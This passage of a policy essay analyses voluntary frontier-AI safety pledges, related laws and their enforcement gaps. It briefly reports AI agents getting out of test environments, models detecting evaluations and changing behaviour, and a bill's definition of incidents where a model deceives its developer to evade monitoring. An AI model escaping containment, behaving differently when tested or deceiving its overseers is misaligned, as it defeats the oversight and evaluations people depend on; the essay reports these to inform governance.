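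These conditions prevent safeguards from collapsing but allow them to decline a long way. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on a hypothetical scale from 0 to 10, and a careless rival that releases a dangerous model rates 2, OpenAI could in principle drop to 3 and still satisfy the last condition. A third company with the same clause could then treat OpenAI as the rival. The other conditions would have to prevent this, and OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

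Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic did much the same when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. All three companies have told their rivals in advance that they may not keep up safety measures alone.

### The laws behind the promises

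| Law or policy | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can enforce it against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
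| New York's RAISE Act | Requires published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal review of new models | Gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release | Nominally voluntary, with unpublished terms |
| FRONTIER Act | Would require outside evaluators and minimum standards for frameworks | House proposal, not law |

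The European backstop is the strongest. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds every company that sells a powerful general-purpose model in the EU, and following the code is one way to show compliance. Meta, which has not signed, must meet the same duties. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their AI agents had got out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, so the first cases may settle how far the Commission's powers reach.

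California's law is the one that deals directly with broken pledges. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this rule by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. Vague wording therefore weakens a framework's promises and also gives the company a legal defence.

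SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company only has to follow the current version, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

The penalty is also small. A company with sales of $60 billion a year takes in $1 million about every nine minutes. In the earlier example, keeping the promise meant a delay that cost $1.2 billion, more than a thousand times a single maximum fine. Any further pressure to keep the promise would have to come from reputation, or from a lawsuit that uses the violation as evidence.

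American federal policy is harder to classify. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, describes the June 2026 order, which set up the 30-day review, as voluntary. That same month the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this turned the review into licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

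So Washington has a real threat, which it has already carried out once, but the threat isn't attached to the accord. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know how the government judges models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that developers of open-weight models weren't sure whether they could submit theirs, and some feared that customers would move towards closed models with the government's apparent approval. A company that skipped its audit might lose the government's goodwill, but nobody can work out the odds, so L in the rule of thumb exists without anyone knowing what triggers it.

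The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would create an official in the Commerce Department to license the outside organisations that check AI developers. The official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

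The White House task force may move sooner. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its deadline is therefore about 12 February, less than two weeks after the accord's last deadline. If the task force uses the companies' results in its advice, the accord's deadlines will have been backed by a threat of government action after all.

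### The six features, commitment by commitment

The table uses the same codes as the one for the thirteen older pledges. The frameworks are Anthropic's policy since February 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Commitment | Target | Outside check | Low cost | Market reward | Coverage | Backstop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Commitment | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial |
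| Dumfries principles | Absent | Absent | Present | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Anthropic's policy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| OpenAI's framework | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| EU code of practice | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present |

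A few of these ratings could reasonably be different. I counted the EU code's backstop as present because the code applies only in the EU, where the law binds everyone, and the Commission has already begun asking questions. The accord's outside check is a promise to hire somebody, so "partial" is generous before 31 December. The market-reward column is nearly useless, since public recognition from a president or a king is enough for a "partial".

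No commitment has a full target or a full outside check. Companies kept all four older pledges that were at least fairly cheap and had at least some government pressure behind them. The accord fits that description, so the six companies will probably have auditors by the new year. Four pledges are little evidence for a forecast, but anyone can check this one within weeks.

The accord's success also resembles that of the German cement makers, because several signers already had internal safety teams and outside testers before September. For them, a pledge to have these adds little. The accord requires the biggest changes from the companies that had the least in place, which are probably xAI and Meta, judging by their safety grades.

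### The case for voluntary commitments, and against

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a defence of the accord in October, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). Londono calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard that the industry sets for itself, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

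Speed is a good argument for the accord. The companies signed in September, and their last deadline is four months later, in January. By contrast, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House task force report had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, Duball reports. The signers also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, and a statute can't be updated that way.

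A weak commitment may also be the only one available, because Trump opposes new legislation and Congress has been deadlocked. Amodei, who has argued for binding rules, signed the accord, and both he and Zuckerberg called it "a start".

Critics reply that a first step can become a substitute for regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that "the only way" to reduce AI's harms is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The survey experiments on voluntary programmes support part of this worry, because even modest programmes made voters and officials less supportive of new rules. Trump's adviser David Sacks has already credited the accord with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety, and he and Amodei disagree about whether the job is finished.

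*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software to the EU's law, and described voluntary commitments by frontier companies as the weakest design. Rost counts an arrangement as accountable only if outsiders can see what a company does, an independent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. By these criteria, the accord lets the board see some of the problem but gives outsiders none of the three. Rost scored the cases alone, using his own framework, and acknowledges that others might score them differently.

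I find the critics more convincing on enforcement and the defenders on timing. The two positions are compatible if the accord produces records that a later law can use, as the carmakers' pledge did. That depends on the records being published, which the accord doesn't require.

Part of the problem is easy to remedy. American law punishes false statements about the present, such as a company's false claim to have an independent auditor, more readily than broken forecasts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices such deceptive claims. When Trump listed the agencies that would go after misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball points out, not the FTC.

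### Where older industries are a poor guide

An AI company that sets a threshold is describing a product that doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic found that better models were out by the time its laboratory trials finished. Other industries' pledges covered things that changed less. Cocoa farms and chicken barns don't change much in five years, and PFOA was the same chemical when companies stopped making it as when they promised to stop. Some changes to an AI company's framework are therefore honest updates, but from outside they look the same as weakened commitments, and a company under pressure will describe a weakened commitment as an update. The strict definition of follow-through is a poor fit here because it counts every change of terms as a failure, including the honest updates.

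The small number of frontier AI companies should help, because six chief executives can negotiate directly with one another. The PFOA programme had eight signers and the soy pact a handful of dominant traders, and both worked while they lasted. But AI companies are racing for a lead that some of them expect to be decisive, whereas no soy trader expected to gain a permanent lead by breaking the pact. Researchers will also have too few companies to judge AI commitments statistically, as they did the chemical industry's pledges by comparing thousands of plants.

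The largest difference may be that there is no agreed way to measure AI safety, whereas emissions are measured in tonnes and sugar in grams. A test score measures how an AI model behaved in the test, and Rost notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make a car do that, but a model can do it without anyone intending it, so an honest company and an honest auditor can both report a wrong result.

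Counting incidents avoids some of these problems. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. Events like these can go into a register, as toxic releases do, and a company could promise to have fewer of them. The count would depend on honest reporting, and a year without incidents would be weak evidence about the risk of the rare disaster people fear most.

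The rule of thumb also fails for that disaster, because it assumes that the prospect of paying for a broken pledge makes companies keep their pledges. A company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion risks causing $5 trillion in damage, it can lose at most a fifth of that amount, so it will be less careful than the harm warrants, even with perfect detection and a willing court. The worst harms may also be impossible to reverse. Tyson could go back to its old antibiotics standard next year, but nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public. For the worst risks, then, a check only helps if it comes before release and somebody can act on the result.
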